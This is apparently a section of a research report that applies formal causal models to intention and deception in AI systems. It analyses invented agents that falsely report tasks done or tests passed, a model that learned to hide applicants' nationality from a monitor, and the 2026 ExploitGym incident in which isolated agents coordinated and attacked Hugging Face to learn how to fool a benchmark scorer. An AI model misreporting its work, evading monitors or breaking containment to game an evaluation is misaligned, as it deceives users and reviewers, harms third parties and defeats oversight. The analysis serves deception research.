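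Two definitions of causation can also give different verdicts on the same model. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) models the same railway with variables for whether each track is blocked, in a case where neither is. Older definitions let the analyst suppose that the left track is blocked. The train would then arrive only if the engineer flipped the switch, so flipping it counts as a cause of the arrival. The modified definition lets the analyst hold variables only at their actual values, so flipping the switch does not count as a cause. In the case of one train or several, by contrast, the definition stays the same and the models differ.

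### What prevents a common extension?

Background possibilities also determine which alternatives a decision has. *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality* (2023) observes that the railway story needs a different model, or gets a completely different answer, if the switch can send the train down a third route that never rejoins the others. The train's arrival then depends on the switch's position, even with only one train.

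The range of alternatives can change a verdict about intention in the same way. Suppose, in a variation written for this report, that the man with two job offers who chose the one that would impress his girlfriend had promised never to take the other, and that the promise does not affect the payoffs. If the modeler holds the promise fixed, the man's only alternative was to take no job, but if the promise can vary, he could also have taken the other job.

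With the promise fixed, he intended to get both the money and the admiration, as in the original comparison with taking no job. If the other job is included, guaranteeing the admiration is enough to make that job the better choice, since it would be worth 9 and the job he took is worth 7. Money and admiration together are then no longer a minimal set, so he did not intend to get the money. The two models can disagree without anyone being mistaken about the promise, the payoffs or what the man believed.

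A conservative extension may add variables but not new values for an existing variable, so no conservative extension can reconcile these two models. Including both versions of the decision as separate variables would not help either, because they would represent the same choice twice, which violates distinctness.

Two models sometimes can't be merged because their variables are linked by definition or constitution, even when the range of alternatives is not in dispute. This doesn't always leave a free choice between the models. In an example that Halpern adapts from Ned Hall, pollsters record how Betty and Edward will vote. One model has a variable for Alice's report about Betty and another for David's report about Edward. A second model replaces Alice's report with a variable for whether the two reports agree. Both reports are in fact "Democrat". In the second model, changing David's report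 to "Republican" while holding the agreement fixed also changes Betty's recorded preference, so David's report is a cause of that record in the second model but not in the first. Adding Alice's report to the second model would violate distinctness, because agreement is defined in terms of the two reports.

Hall considered the second verdict silly. Halpern replies that it would be reasonable if a pollster had learned only that Betty and Edward had the same preference, and had worked out Betty's from David's report. Finding out how the pollsters got their information would show which model is accurate. In the railway case, by contrast, everyone can know everything about the switch, the tracks and the train without learning whether the number of trains may vary.

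When models include a normality ordering, Halpern requires a conservative extension to preserve which settings of the old variables are at least as normal as what actually happened. Two models that disagree about this therefore cannot have a common conservative extension, even if their variables and equations are identical.

In the hospital where none of the 100 doctors treats Billy, suppose that the assigned doctor habitually neglects patients and a particular colleague habitually steps in. If we rank outcomes by duty, the colleague treating Billy is less normal than what happened, so the colleague's failure to treat him is not a cause of his continuing illness. If we rank them by habit, his treatment by the colleague is more normal than what happened, so the failure is a cause. A model that extended both of these models would have to rank that treatment as both less normal and more normal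 than what happened.

Ward and colleagues' 2024 definition of intention contains no normality ordering. This kind of conflict therefore arises for intention only if the modeler uses such an ordering for another purpose, such as deciding which alternatives the agent had.

### Could one model include every possibility?

McDonald argues in *Causal Models and Causal Relativism* that every causal model must hold some things fixed, so we cannot avoid disagreements that arise this way by switching to a universal model. The argument uses an example from Hausman, Stern and Weinberger, in which a cylinder of gas has a plunger that can be locked in place or left free to move. When the plunger is locked, its position determines the volume of the gas, and the volume affects the pressure. When it is free, the weight on top determines the pressure, and the pressure affects the volume. Unlocking the plunger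 therefore reverses the direction of an equation. An intervention within a single model cannot do this, because it leaves the equations for all other variables unchanged.

Even if someone found another way to represent every possibility at once, almost everything would become a direct cause of almost everything that came later. McDonald imagines a car parked near Seattle in 1932. The car could instead have travelled through a wormhole to Wuhan and killed the first person with Covid-19 before the virus spread, which is physically possible but extremely unlikely. If that possibility counts, the car being parked was a direct cause of the pandemic. A useful model has to hold something fixed, and the agreed requirements do not determine what. McDonald concludes that causation itself is relative to background possibilities.

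### When the evidence is short

Two models may also disagree because nobody knows enough about the agent. Suppose an investigator knows that Bob lit a fire in his garage that destroyed Alice's car and brought him the insurance money, but doesn't know why he lit it. In one model, Bob wanted only the money, and in another, he wanted only to destroy the car. Both models fit what he did, but he intended to destroy the car only in the second.

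At most one of these models is accurate, because they attribute incompatible goals to the same man. Both could be wrong, for example if he wanted the money and also wanted to destroy the car. It would help to know whether he would have lit the fire if the garage had been uninsured. Likewise, two models can attribute different beliefs and goals to an AI and both fit all of its observed behavior.

This is evidential underdetermination, where the available evidence doesn't determine which model is accurate. The railway case shows conceptual underdetermination, where the criteria for aptness leave a choice between models even when we know all the facts. To tell the two apart, we can ask whether the models would still disagree if we knew everything about the situation, including what the agent believed and wanted and what it would have done in other circumstances. If they would, the underdetermination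 is conceptual.

The difference affects what one can do about a disagreement. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest assigning probabilities to causal models when it is uncertain which is correct, which gives a probability that one event caused another. Alrajeh and colleagues do something similar for policymakers, basing the probabilities on how reliable each expert seems. An investigator could reasonably assign a probability of 0.7 to the model in which Bob wanted the money. It is much less clear what that probability would mean for the model in which the number of trains may vary, because there is no fact about which model is correct unless some further principle makes one set of background possibilities correct.

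Two models can also disagree because the modeling is unfinished. Stability concerns every apt extension of a model, including those nobody has thought of, so a model that has passed every check so far could still be inapt. Halpern compares this to a child who believes that throwing a rock is enough to break a bottle and only later learns that the rock has to hit it. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a series of increasingly detailed models. If the verdict stops changing after some point, they regard this as a strong reason to accept the model at that point. But a modeler who has built only the first few models may not know whether the verdict has settled.

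Even if we find no fault in either of two models, they may therefore not both be apt. They may also have a common extension that we haven't found. To show that they have none, we would need to identify a specific obstacle, such as incompatible ranges for the same decision. Even then, each model's own verdict might change as we add variables to it.

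## What does the disagreement look like when an AI's report misleads someone?

Two apt models of a case about trains or job offers can have no common extension, and the same can happen when an AI system misleads someone with a report. The three cases below, including their numbers, are invented for this report. In each, everyone agrees about what the agent did, what it gained, and what would have followed if it had said anything else. A critic then argues for rejecting one of the models.

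### The status report

An AI agent stops a task before finishing it and has to send its user a status report. The agent gains 1 if the user believes the task is done, and the user believes whatever the report says. The agent sends "Done". It would have sent the same message if it had finished, so by the behavioural test that Ward and colleagues proposed in 2023, it does not believe the task is done.

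Two other messages are relevant. "Done, minor notes" adds a few remarks about formatting. The user would still believe the task was done, but writing the notes would make the report late, and the agent would lose 0.1 for that. With "Not finished", the report would arrive on time and the user would learn the truth.

Let R be the report, let B be 1 if the user believes the task is done, let L be 1 if the report is late, and let U be the agent's utility. In the two-option model, the agent can only choose between the two false reports:

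- R is "Done" or "Done, minor notes"
- B = 1
- L = 1 if R is "Done, minor notes", and 0 otherwise
- U = B − 0.1L

The three-option model gives R another value and changes the equation for B:

- R is "Done", "Done, minor notes" or "Not finished"
- B = 0 if R is "Not finished", and 1 otherwise
- L = 1 if R is "Done, minor notes", and 0 otherwise
- U = B − 0.1L

"Done" is worth 1 in both models, so a guaranteed outcome has to bring an alternative up to 1.

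| Guaranteed outcome | Value of "Done, minor notes" | Value of "Not finished" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0 |
| User believes the task is done | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 |
| Report is on time | 1 | 0 |

In the two-option model, only the column for "Done, minor notes" counts. Guaranteeing the belief changes nothing, because the user would have believed the task was done either way. Guaranteeing an on-time report makes the notes as good as the bare "Done". So the agent intended to be on time but did not intend the false belief.

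In the three-option model, if the user were guaranteed to hold the false belief, "Not finished" would be as good as "Done". So the agent intended the false belief as well as the punctuality. Since the agent did not hold that belief itself, it deceived its user.

Both models correctly describe what would follow from each report they include. The report, the belief and the lateness are distinct, since a user can doubt a report and a slow server can delay one. No variable stands for a gerrymandered property, and neither model leaves out a partial mediator. The values of R are exclusive because the agent sends only one report. Whether they are exhaustive depends on whether the agent might have sent "Not finished". If it might have, the two-option model omits a possibility. Otherwise, the three-option model includes one too many. As with the number of trains, we have to decide what may vary before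 we can apply the exhaustiveness requirement.

B = 1 is arguably not a real equation, since nothing in the two-option model could leave the user without the belief. To fix this, let V be 1 if the user opens the report, and let B = V. B can then take both values, and the verdict stays the same because the agent's choice between the two false reports still has no effect on B.

Stability cannot decide between the models either, because both verdicts are stable. Every conservative extension of the two-option model keeps B at 1 for both reports. No agent intends something that would happen whatever it did, so adding variables cannot change the verdict "no". In the three-option model, the verdict "yes" rests on two calculations: no alternative reaches 1 without a guarantee, and "Not finished" reaches 1 when the belief is guaranteed. Both use only variables already in the model, and a conservative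 extension must preserve all relations among those, so it cannot change this verdict either. Since these stable verdicts conflict, the two models have no common apt extension.

For the same reason, a conservative extension cannot overturn a positive verdict about intention. A set of outcomes that is minimal in one model is also minimal in every conservative extension, because any smaller part of it also consists of old variables. In the earlier example about the length of a report, the agent intended the false belief once the model included length, and adding more variables cannot reverse that. A negative verdict is less secure, because adding a missing variable may complete a minimal set. The reverse is true of causation, where a negative verdict is secure by Halpern's theorem.

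### When is a rarely used option a serious possibility?

The critic's remaining condition is that a model may represent only serious possibilities. *Actual Causation* (Fischer 2021) examines the version defended by Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer, who tell modelers to leave out values that "we are not willing to take seriously". In the case of the unwatered plants, this excludes the Queen and leaves only the gardener as a cause.

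Fischer then imagines someone who is convinced that watering these plants is the Queen's job, and that the gardener is not supposed to do it. Following the same rule, this person leaves the gardener out of the causal model, and the Queen's failure becomes the only cause. An eccentric opinion has shaped the model as well as the judgment drawn from it. The status report could be abused in the same way. A developer who never expected the agent to admit failure could leave out "Not finished", and the conclusion that the agent did not intend to mislead anyone would then rest on the developer's low expectations.

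Modelers may not notice they are doing this. Fischer cites experiments by Phillips and Cushman in which people under time pressure were less likely to judge immoral or irrational actions possible. Someone with a high opinion of an AI system might overlook a deceptive option in the same way.

A modeler could count how often the agent uses an option instead of asking what anyone expects, but it is hard to say how rare "Not finished" must be before the modeler may leave it out. Halpern discusses a similar problem about elections, from Jonathan Livengood. Candidate A wins with 17 votes, B gets 2 and C gets none. The votes for B are causes of A's victory only if C is on the ballot, because then, if enough of A's supporters had switched to C, one more vote moving from B to C could have kept A from winning. Halpern can avoid this result by treating the votes of firm supporters as fixed, but he finds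 this solution "somewhat draconian" and asks how strong a preference must be before a modeler may treat it as fixed.

Any cut-off would also favour agents that lie consistently. Suppose an agent admits failure one time in five, which is often enough for that option to be included in the model. When it lies, it counts as intending the false belief. If further training stops it from ever admitting failure, the option drops out of the model, and the agent no longer counts as intending the belief when it tells the same lie.

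The options the agent had seem a better guide. If it had to report through a form with two buttons, "Done" and "Done, minor notes", it had no honest option, so the two-option model is right and whoever designed the form is at fault. If it reported in free text, it could have written "Not finished", even if it rarely does. Looking at the interface should therefore settle some disagreements about intention.

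But ability lets in too much. An agent that writes free text could also have written "Finished", which is worth exactly as much to it as "Done". One alternative is then as good as the actual report without any guarantee. The smallest set of outcomes that makes an alternative good enough is the empty set, so the agent intended nothing at all, and any liar with a synonym would escape. (To avoid such a tie, the notes in the example cost 0.1.)

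The analyst could treat reports with the same effects as one option, or could test the alternatives one at a time, which the wording of Ward and colleagues' 2024 definition allows. With that test, a longer list of alternatives could only add to what an agent intended. The man with two job offers would intend to get the money even if the other job had been open to him. The two verdicts on the status report are the same under either approach. Still, the need for these repairs shows that a list of everything the agent could have done is not yet a usable reference set.

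### The code reviewer

A coding agent submits a change to a program, and the tests fail. The agent gets a payoff of 1 if a reviewer approves the change. It can falsely report that the tests pass or honestly report that they fail. The false report completes the last item on a checklist and leads the reviewer to think that the tests pass.

The reviewer approves any change with a complete checklist, even if they have doubts about the tests, unless they have seen a test fail. The agent sends the false report, and the reviewer approves the change.

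Let F be 1 if the report is false and 0 if it is honest, let C be 1 if the checklist is complete, and let A be 1 if the reviewer approves. The behavioural model has no separate variable for the reviewer's belief:

- C = F
- A = C
- U = A

Here the analyst infers the reviewer's belief from the reviewer's decision, as Ward and colleagues did in the war game. The reviewer acts like someone who knows that the tests pass, and would have acted differently knowing that the tests fail, so by the behavioural test the reviewer believes that they pass.

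The separate-belief model adds a variable B, which is 1 if the reviewer thinks that the tests pass:

- C = F
- B = F
- A = C
- U = A

The false report is worth 1 in both models, so an alternative has to reach 1.

| Guaranteed outcome | Value of honesty in the behavioural model | Value of honesty in the separate-belief model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Checklist is complete | 1 | 1 |
| Reviewer approves | 1 | 1 |
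| Reviewer thinks the tests pass | Same as approval: 1 | 0 |

In the behavioural model, the agent intended the reviewer to approve, and the approval shows what the reviewer believes. That belief is false and the agent does not share it, so the agent deceived the reviewer.

In the separate-belief model, guaranteeing the belief achieves nothing, because an honest report would still leave the checklist incomplete. Guaranteeing both the belief and a complete checklist would be enough, but so would guaranteeing the checklist alone. The belief is therefore an unintended by-product, like the destruction of Alice's car in the garage fire.

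Completing the checklist is different, because the agent's plan needs it. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee and intends every necessary step, such as getting the beans and operating the espresso machine. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. In the separate-belief model, no such path runs through B. A longer list of alternatives could therefore change the verdict on the status report, but it cannot change the verdict on B.

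### A dispute about models or about the word "belief"?

Both models are accurate, and the values of their variables are exclusive and exhaustive. A false report, an honest one and a reviewer with doubts are all realistic possibilities. Evident Mediation does not require the behavioural model to include B, since B does not mediate between any of its variables. Halpern notes that adding a variable commits the modeler to being able to intervene on it, and B meets this condition. One could change the reviewer's opinion without changing the checklist by mentioning that the test server has been unreliable lately.

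A critic of the separate-belief model will say that believing something is the same as being ready to act on it. If so, A and B represent the same thing, which violates distinctness. A critic of the behavioural model will say that the model has no variable for what the reviewer thinks, so we cannot use it to answer a question about belief.

Neither critic has found a mistake about what causes what. If they relabel B as "the reviewer would say yes if asked whether the tests pass", both can accept the larger model, which is a conservative extension of the smaller one. They will also agree that the agent intended the approval but did not intend the reviewer to be ready to say yes. They will disagree only about whether "belief" in the definition of deception refers to the approval or to the readiness to say yes. That dispute is about meaning, whereas the dispute about the status report remains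 even when everyone uses "belief" the same way.

The meaning of "belief" still matters, because it determines whether the agent deceived anyone. Ward and colleagues argue that their behavioural notion is the relevant one when agents have an incentive to influence each other's behaviour. That fits the coding agent, which gains from the approval whatever the reviewer thinks. But suppose the reviewer suspects the report is false and approves anyway because the checklist is complete. The reviewer behaves as before, so under the behavioural notion they still believe that the tests pass, and the agent has still deceived them. It would be more natural to say that the agent exploited the checklist without deceiving anyone.

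The separate-belief model also has the awkward result that the agent may have known its false report would mislead the reviewer and yet not have deceived them. One remedy is to broaden the definition of intention. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent, where the agent wants the outcome. Indirect intent also includes the almost certain side effects of what someone wants. In an example they take from Hal Ashton, a person who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance indirectly intends murder. If indirect intent were enough for deception, an agent that foresaw the reviewer's false belief would have intended it in both models. But Bob would then also have intended to destroy Alice's car.

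The two meanings of "belief" lead to different verdicts here only because the reviewer's opinion doesn't affect the decision. Suppose approval required both a complete checklist and a reviewer who thinks the tests pass. Guaranteeing only one of these would leave honesty worth 0, and guaranteeing both would raise it to 1, so the agent would intend both. If either were enough for approval, guaranteeing the reviewer's opinion alone would make honesty worth 1, so the agent would again intend the reviewer to think the tests pass. Both models lead to the same verdict if reviewers don't approve changes they have doubts about, so an investigator could start by checking whether they do.

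### How normal is an honest report?

Fischer instead suggests that people who disagree about whether an option is worth considering should each keep it in the model and say how normal they take it to be. Otherwise it is hard to tell what they disagree about. Fischer's example is a dispute over whether rescue missions in the Mediterranean contributed to a rise in migrant deaths between 2015 and 2016. Someone who leaves a factor out of the model may think it has no effect, or may refuse to consider changing it. Similarly, an analyst who leaves out the report "Not finished" could mean that the agent was unable to send it, or that nobody expected the agent to send it.

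Following this advice, we use the three-option model of the status report. Suppose the agent has been in this position 100 times, each time with an unfinished task. It sent "Done" 90 times, "Done, minor notes" 7 times and "Not finished" 3 times. On one of the 90 occasions, did "Done" cause the user's false belief?

The user lacks the belief only if the agent sends "Not finished", so only that contrast could show that the report caused the belief. Without a normality ordering, that contrast is enough to show this. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's restriction, the contrast must also be at least as normal as what actually happened.

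To apply the restriction, we have to compare two courses of events. Beckers and Vennekens (2015), in *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic*, explain that a variable that depends on others is typical if it has the value its equation gives it. The belief, the lateness and the utility follow their equations whichever report the agent sends, so the comparison depends only on the report.

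If we rank the reports by frequency, "Not finished" is less normal than "Done", because it occurred on 3 occasions and "Done" occurred on 90. The contrast therefore fails the test, and the report did not cause the belief. If we instead rank the reports by what agents ought to do, "Not finished" is more normal, so the contrast passes and the report did cause the belief.

Both rankings use the same variables and equations, so no rule for choosing variables can exclude either ranking. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), a later paper by Halpern and Hitchcock, holds that there should be an objective fact about the equations once someone has selected appropriate variables. It offers tools for describing how causal models differ, but no technique for settling which one is right.

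### Intending a belief without causing it

The normality rankings do not affect what the agent intended, because Ward and colleagues' definition of intention does not use a ranking. In the three-option model, the agent intended the false belief. According to their Theorem 7, the agent's decision should then be an actual cause of that belief in the agent's own model. But the theorem's definition of causation does not use a normality ranking either, and its proof compares the agent's policy with an alternative policy that need not be normal.

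The theorem fails under the frequency ranking. The agent sent the report to produce the belief, and the user formed that belief and would not have formed it after an honest report, yet under this ranking the report did not cause it. Anyone who ranks by frequency and defines deception as intentionally causing a false belief would have to conclude that the agent did not deceive its user. If an analyst instead used frequency to choose the reference set, the set would no longer include "not finished", and the agent would not even have intended the belief.

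The frequency ranking implies that a habit of lying stops lies from having effects, which is a good reason to reject it for this purpose. Under this ranking, an agent that is honest 97 times out of 100 counts as causing a false belief each time it lies, but an agent that lies 51 times out of 100 never does, because honesty is slightly less common than lying.

The verdict also depends on which agents' frequencies are used to decide what is normal. Suppose other agents doing the same work send "Not finished" 80 times out of 100 when they have not finished. Honesty is then normal for agents in general, even though it is abnormal for this agent.

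Ranking by duty has some support in the law. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that if a seat belt that fails to meet the legal standard breaks in a car accident, the break could count as a cause of a death. If the belt meets the standard and breaks under extreme force, the blame falls on the circumstances of the accident. An AI agent's instructions could set a similar standard by requiring accurate reports. But duties can conflict. If the company deploying the agent told it to keep every report positive, reporting "Done" might be normal under company policy but abnormal by ordinary morality.

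Blanchard and Schaffer see such conflicts as a reason to do without normality orderings. In an example Fischer reports, the speed limit is 55 miles per hour and most people exceed it, so driving at 55 is normal by law but abnormal by frequency. Without an ordering, the agent's report counts as causing the belief, as it does under the ranking by duty.

Beckers and Vennekens would keep both kinds of normality but represent them separately, with one set of probabilities for how things tend to behave and another for how they ought to behave. In their version of the story about the office pens, the professor takes a pen with probability 0.7 and the administrative assistant with probability 0.8, and the pens run out if both do. If we rank by these probabilities alone, neither caused the shortage, because each was more likely to take a pen than to leave it. But the professor ought not to take pens.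 If we replace the professor's 0.7 with a much lower probability, the professor counts as a cause and the assistant still doesn't.

Beckers and Vennekens reconstruct Halpern and Hitchcock's test by replacing frequencies with norms wherever a norm exists, then comparing probabilities. If agents ought to admit that a task is unfinished, this procedure makes the status report a cause of the false belief. But the procedure gives norms priority over frequencies, and nothing in the variables or equations requires that.

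Halpern's definition allows two courses of events to be incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as normal as the other. An analyst who thinks honesty is more normal by duty but less normal by frequency might treat the two reports this way instead of choosing between the rankings. But the definition requires the contrast to be at least as normal as what happened, and an incomparable contrast is not. The report therefore does not count as a cause, which is also the verdict under the frequency ranking.

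Halpern also describes a milder use of normality, which grades causes instead of excluding them. Jack and Jill live in an overwhelmingly Republican district, and neither of them votes. Jack would normally have voted Republican, but assumed his vote would make no difference. Jill would normally have voted Democrat, but was disgusted by the process. To show that either abstention was a cause of the Republican victory, we have to imagine that person voting Democrat, which would be highly abnormal for Jack. Only Jill's abstention was a cause if we exclude abnormal contrasts, but if we use normality to grade causes, both abstentions were causes and Jill's was a much better one.

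In the status report case, grading causes would make "Done" a poor cause of the false belief under the frequency ranking and a good one under the ranking by duty, but "Done" would be a cause under both. This would remove the conflict for anyone whose definition of deception requires only that the agent cause the belief to some degree. It would not resolve the disagreement between the two-option and three-option models, which is about intention.

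The table lists the verdicts, along with a critic's main reason for rejecting each model.

| Case | Model | Verdict on the false belief | Main reason to reject the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status report | Two options | Not intended | The agent was able to send "Not finished" |
| Status report | Three options | Intended | "Not finished" was not a serious possibility |
| Code reviewer | Belief read off approval | Intended | A reviewer can approve a change despite doubting the report |
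| Code reviewer | Belief as a separate variable | Not intended | Believing something is just being ready to act on it |
| Status report with a normality ordering | Three options, ranked by frequency | Intended, but the report did not cause it | Habitual lies would have no effects |
| Status report with a normality ordering | Three options, ranked by duty | Intended, and the report caused it | Duties can conflict, and causation should not depend on them |

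## Does this disagreement arise in tests of real AI systems?

The status report and code reviewer examples specified payoffs, beliefs and options. Real AI systems don't come with these, so a tester has to infer them from what a system does, from the reasoning it writes out, or from the network itself. If two testers reach opposite verdicts about intention, they may need more evidence, or they may have a disagreement that no evidence would settle, like the one about the number of trains.

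### Guaranteeing an outcome to see what changes

In 2024, Ward and colleagues tried out the behavioural version of their definition of intention. The tester observes the agent, then guarantees an outcome and observes it again. Write Γ(M) for the policy the agent adopts in a situation M. The agent intended the outcomes **Y** in the settings W if

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with **Y** held in W at the values it had under the original policy)

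and no smaller set of outcomes or settings would have changed its policy. The tester doesn't need to know the agent's utility or choose a reference set, because the agent picks its own alternative.

They applied this to agents that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and tries to reach a coin, normally at the right end. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the right end. When they put the coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and still ran to the end. Guaranteeing the coin had not changed its policy, so it had not intended to get the coin. A second agent had trained on levels with coins in many places. With the coin directly in front of it, this agent no longer headed for the end of the level, so it had intended to get the coin.

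On an ordinary level, an agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the end both run to the right and end up with the coin. Because this behaviour fits a model with either goal, it is a case of evidential underdetermination. Moving the coin distinguished between the two models.

Ward and colleagues point out that a tester should check every set of outcomes that includes the coin, which is not feasible. Their result shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself. This limitation would matter in the earlier example about report length, where honesty was as good as lying only if the agent was guaranteed both the user's belief and a short report. A tester who guaranteed only the belief would see the agent keep lying and conclude that it did not intend the belief. With both guarantees, an agent that lies only when lying is strictly better would tell the truth. Two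 testers could therefore disagree because one left out a guarantee, and running the missing test would resolve the disagreement.

Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, using sentences in the prompt as guarantees. In one test, a user who thinks they are having a heart attack asks about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. If the user adds that an ambulance is already coming, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help.

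In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept hinting when the user mentioned an apple. In one version, GPT-4 was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It then worked on getting the user to say "monkey", and moved on to "banana" once the user had done so. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the intermediate step as well as the goal.

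These tests are demonstrations rather than measurements. Ward and colleagues count a response as changed if its meaning differs, and acknowledge that GPT-4's answers can depend on the prompt in subtle ways. Adding a sentence that guarantees an outcome may also change which information the model uses or which goals it pursues.

### The translation that GPT-4 later refused

This disagreement arose in a test of GPT-4. A user asked it to translate into English a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user made the same request but added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed when the user was guaranteed to know how to make C-4, so a naive application of the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

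Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations and do not choose between them. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4. It would then resemble the man who ran over a pedestrian without realising it was his uncle, and teaching the user to make C-4 would have been unintentional. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known what the instructions were for all along, but the mention of C-4 led it to give avoiding harm more weight relative to being helpful. In that case, teaching the user may have been intentional.

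The added sentence named the explosive and also guaranteed that the user knew how to make it. Under either interpretation, the name rather than the guarantee changed GPT-4's answer. A tester could check this by naming C-4 without mentioning what the user knows. If GPT-4 still refused, the refusal would not be evidence that it had intended to teach the user anything.

The same problem can arise with a false report. In an example constructed for this report, a coding agent's tests fail, but it reports that they pass. A tester repeats the episode but adds a line stating that the reviewer already believes the tests pass, and this time the agent reports the failure.

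The agent may have lied to produce the belief and no longer needed to. It may instead have overlooked the failure in a long log, and the added line made it look again. Or it may have known about the failure but been concentrating on finishing the job, and the line reminded it to be honest. Two further tests would distinguish these explanations.

| Further test | It wanted the reviewer to believe the tests passed | It had overlooked the failure | The added line changed its priorities |
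|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the tests without saying what the reviewer believes | Still reports a pass | Reports the failure | Reports the failure |
| Just before the report, ask a copy of the agent how the tests went | "They failed" | "They passed" | "They failed" |

The copy might lie when questioned, and the question could make it reread the log, which the tester would have to prevent. The tester would also have to repeat both tests many times, in different words, because a language model's answers vary. But the three explanations attribute different beliefs and goals to the agent, so the dispute is factual, and better experiments could make progress on it.

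### What would count as a clear example of deception?

Testing every case this way is slow, so some researchers hope to build a detector that recognises deceptive intent, perhaps from a model's internal activity. To check whether a detector works, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Three Google DeepMind researchers argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has enough such examples yet, because the labels already depend on claims about a model's beliefs and goals.

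The three researchers adapt a classification from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators passively, by its shape. An opossum plays dead in response to a threat, but by instinct. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will then believe. Only the last kind is strategic deception, which is what the researchers want a detector to find.

It can be hard to tell a strategy from a conditioned response. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests a conditioned response.

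The paper discusses a language model with a similar ambiguity. Researchers trained it to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which then made the decision. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The model may have been planning to conceal something from the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of describing some nationalities harshly. The three researchers think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but they say that finding out would take further investigation.

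Ward and colleagues' method suggests an experiment in which the tester removes the monitor and tells the model so. A model that had been hiding the applicants' nationality would no longer have a reason to, whereas a habit would persist. A change in behaviour would be stronger evidence than no change, because a model might also carry on as before if it failed to understand that the monitor was gone.

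Role-play is harder to deal with. Researchers often get a model to deceive by putting it in a fictional scenario that encourages deception. According to the paper, it is unclear whether the model then intends to deceive anyone or is following an instruction to play a part. Suppose a prompt casts a model as a car salesman who hides defects. If the tester adds that the customer already believes the car is sound, a salesman would have no reason to lie, so a model that was only playing one realistically would stop lying too. Guaranteeing the belief therefore doesn't show whether the model intended to deceive or was only playing a part.

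A fact from outside the story might show whether the model was only playing a part. The tester could let the model discover that a real person was about to buy a real car on its advice. If it then broke character, it had probably been playing a part. If it stayed in character whatever it learned, it is hard to say what further fact would show that it was only acting. The paper allows that the beliefs and goals of current language models may be underdetermined in the worst case. A dispute about such a model might then be a conceptual one about whether deceiving in every circumstance while "in character" differs from intending to deceive.

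A prompt can also change what a model believes. If a model contradicts something it said in another context, it may be lying, or the new context may have persuaded it, in which case it isn't deceiving. The behavioural test for belief would require showing the model the truth. That usually means adding text to the prompt, which can have side effects, as in the translation example.

One workaround is to take the labels from the model's written reasoning. The three researchers consider this sound for current models, though it may not remain a complete solution. Written reasoning was also the main evidence in the largest investigation so far of why AI agents misbehaved in a test.

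### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires them to break into a program through one specified vulnerability. An agent must prove it got in by retrieving a piece of data called a flag. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, a news site, OpenAI at first reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark.

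METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

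The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It examined 100 agents that had joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined, and tagged each with every motive it found in the agent's reasoning.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
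| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the first two tags. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick one primary motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might seek other agents' transcripts to learn about the scorer.

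Ward and colleagues' definition does not rank motives. If learning about the scorer and finding a solution were each enough to make the attack unnecessary, each would form a minimal set, and the agent would have intended both. The agent would also have intended both if only the two together were enough. So OpenAI's first account and METR's could both be right about what the agent intended, even though they disagree about its main motive.

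The agents could already compute the flag for any task, which also supports METR's view. They had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags within hours of setting up their message board. They did not simply submit the flag, because they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Many also had little reason to steal a legitimate solution, because they were confident that their own task was impossible. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability.

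This was almost an accidental test of intention. The agents were guaranteed the flag and attacked Hugging Face anyway, so they weren't after the flag alone. But an agent whose task was possible would still have benefited from a stolen solution that used the specified vulnerability, so the guarantee doesn't rule out that the agents attacked to steal one.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set it up to read transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the computed flags. In an accurate causal model, learning how to fool a transcript check could not have improved any agent's score, so no agent could have intended it as a means to a better score. The definition avoids this result by using the agent's own causal model, in which the check existed.

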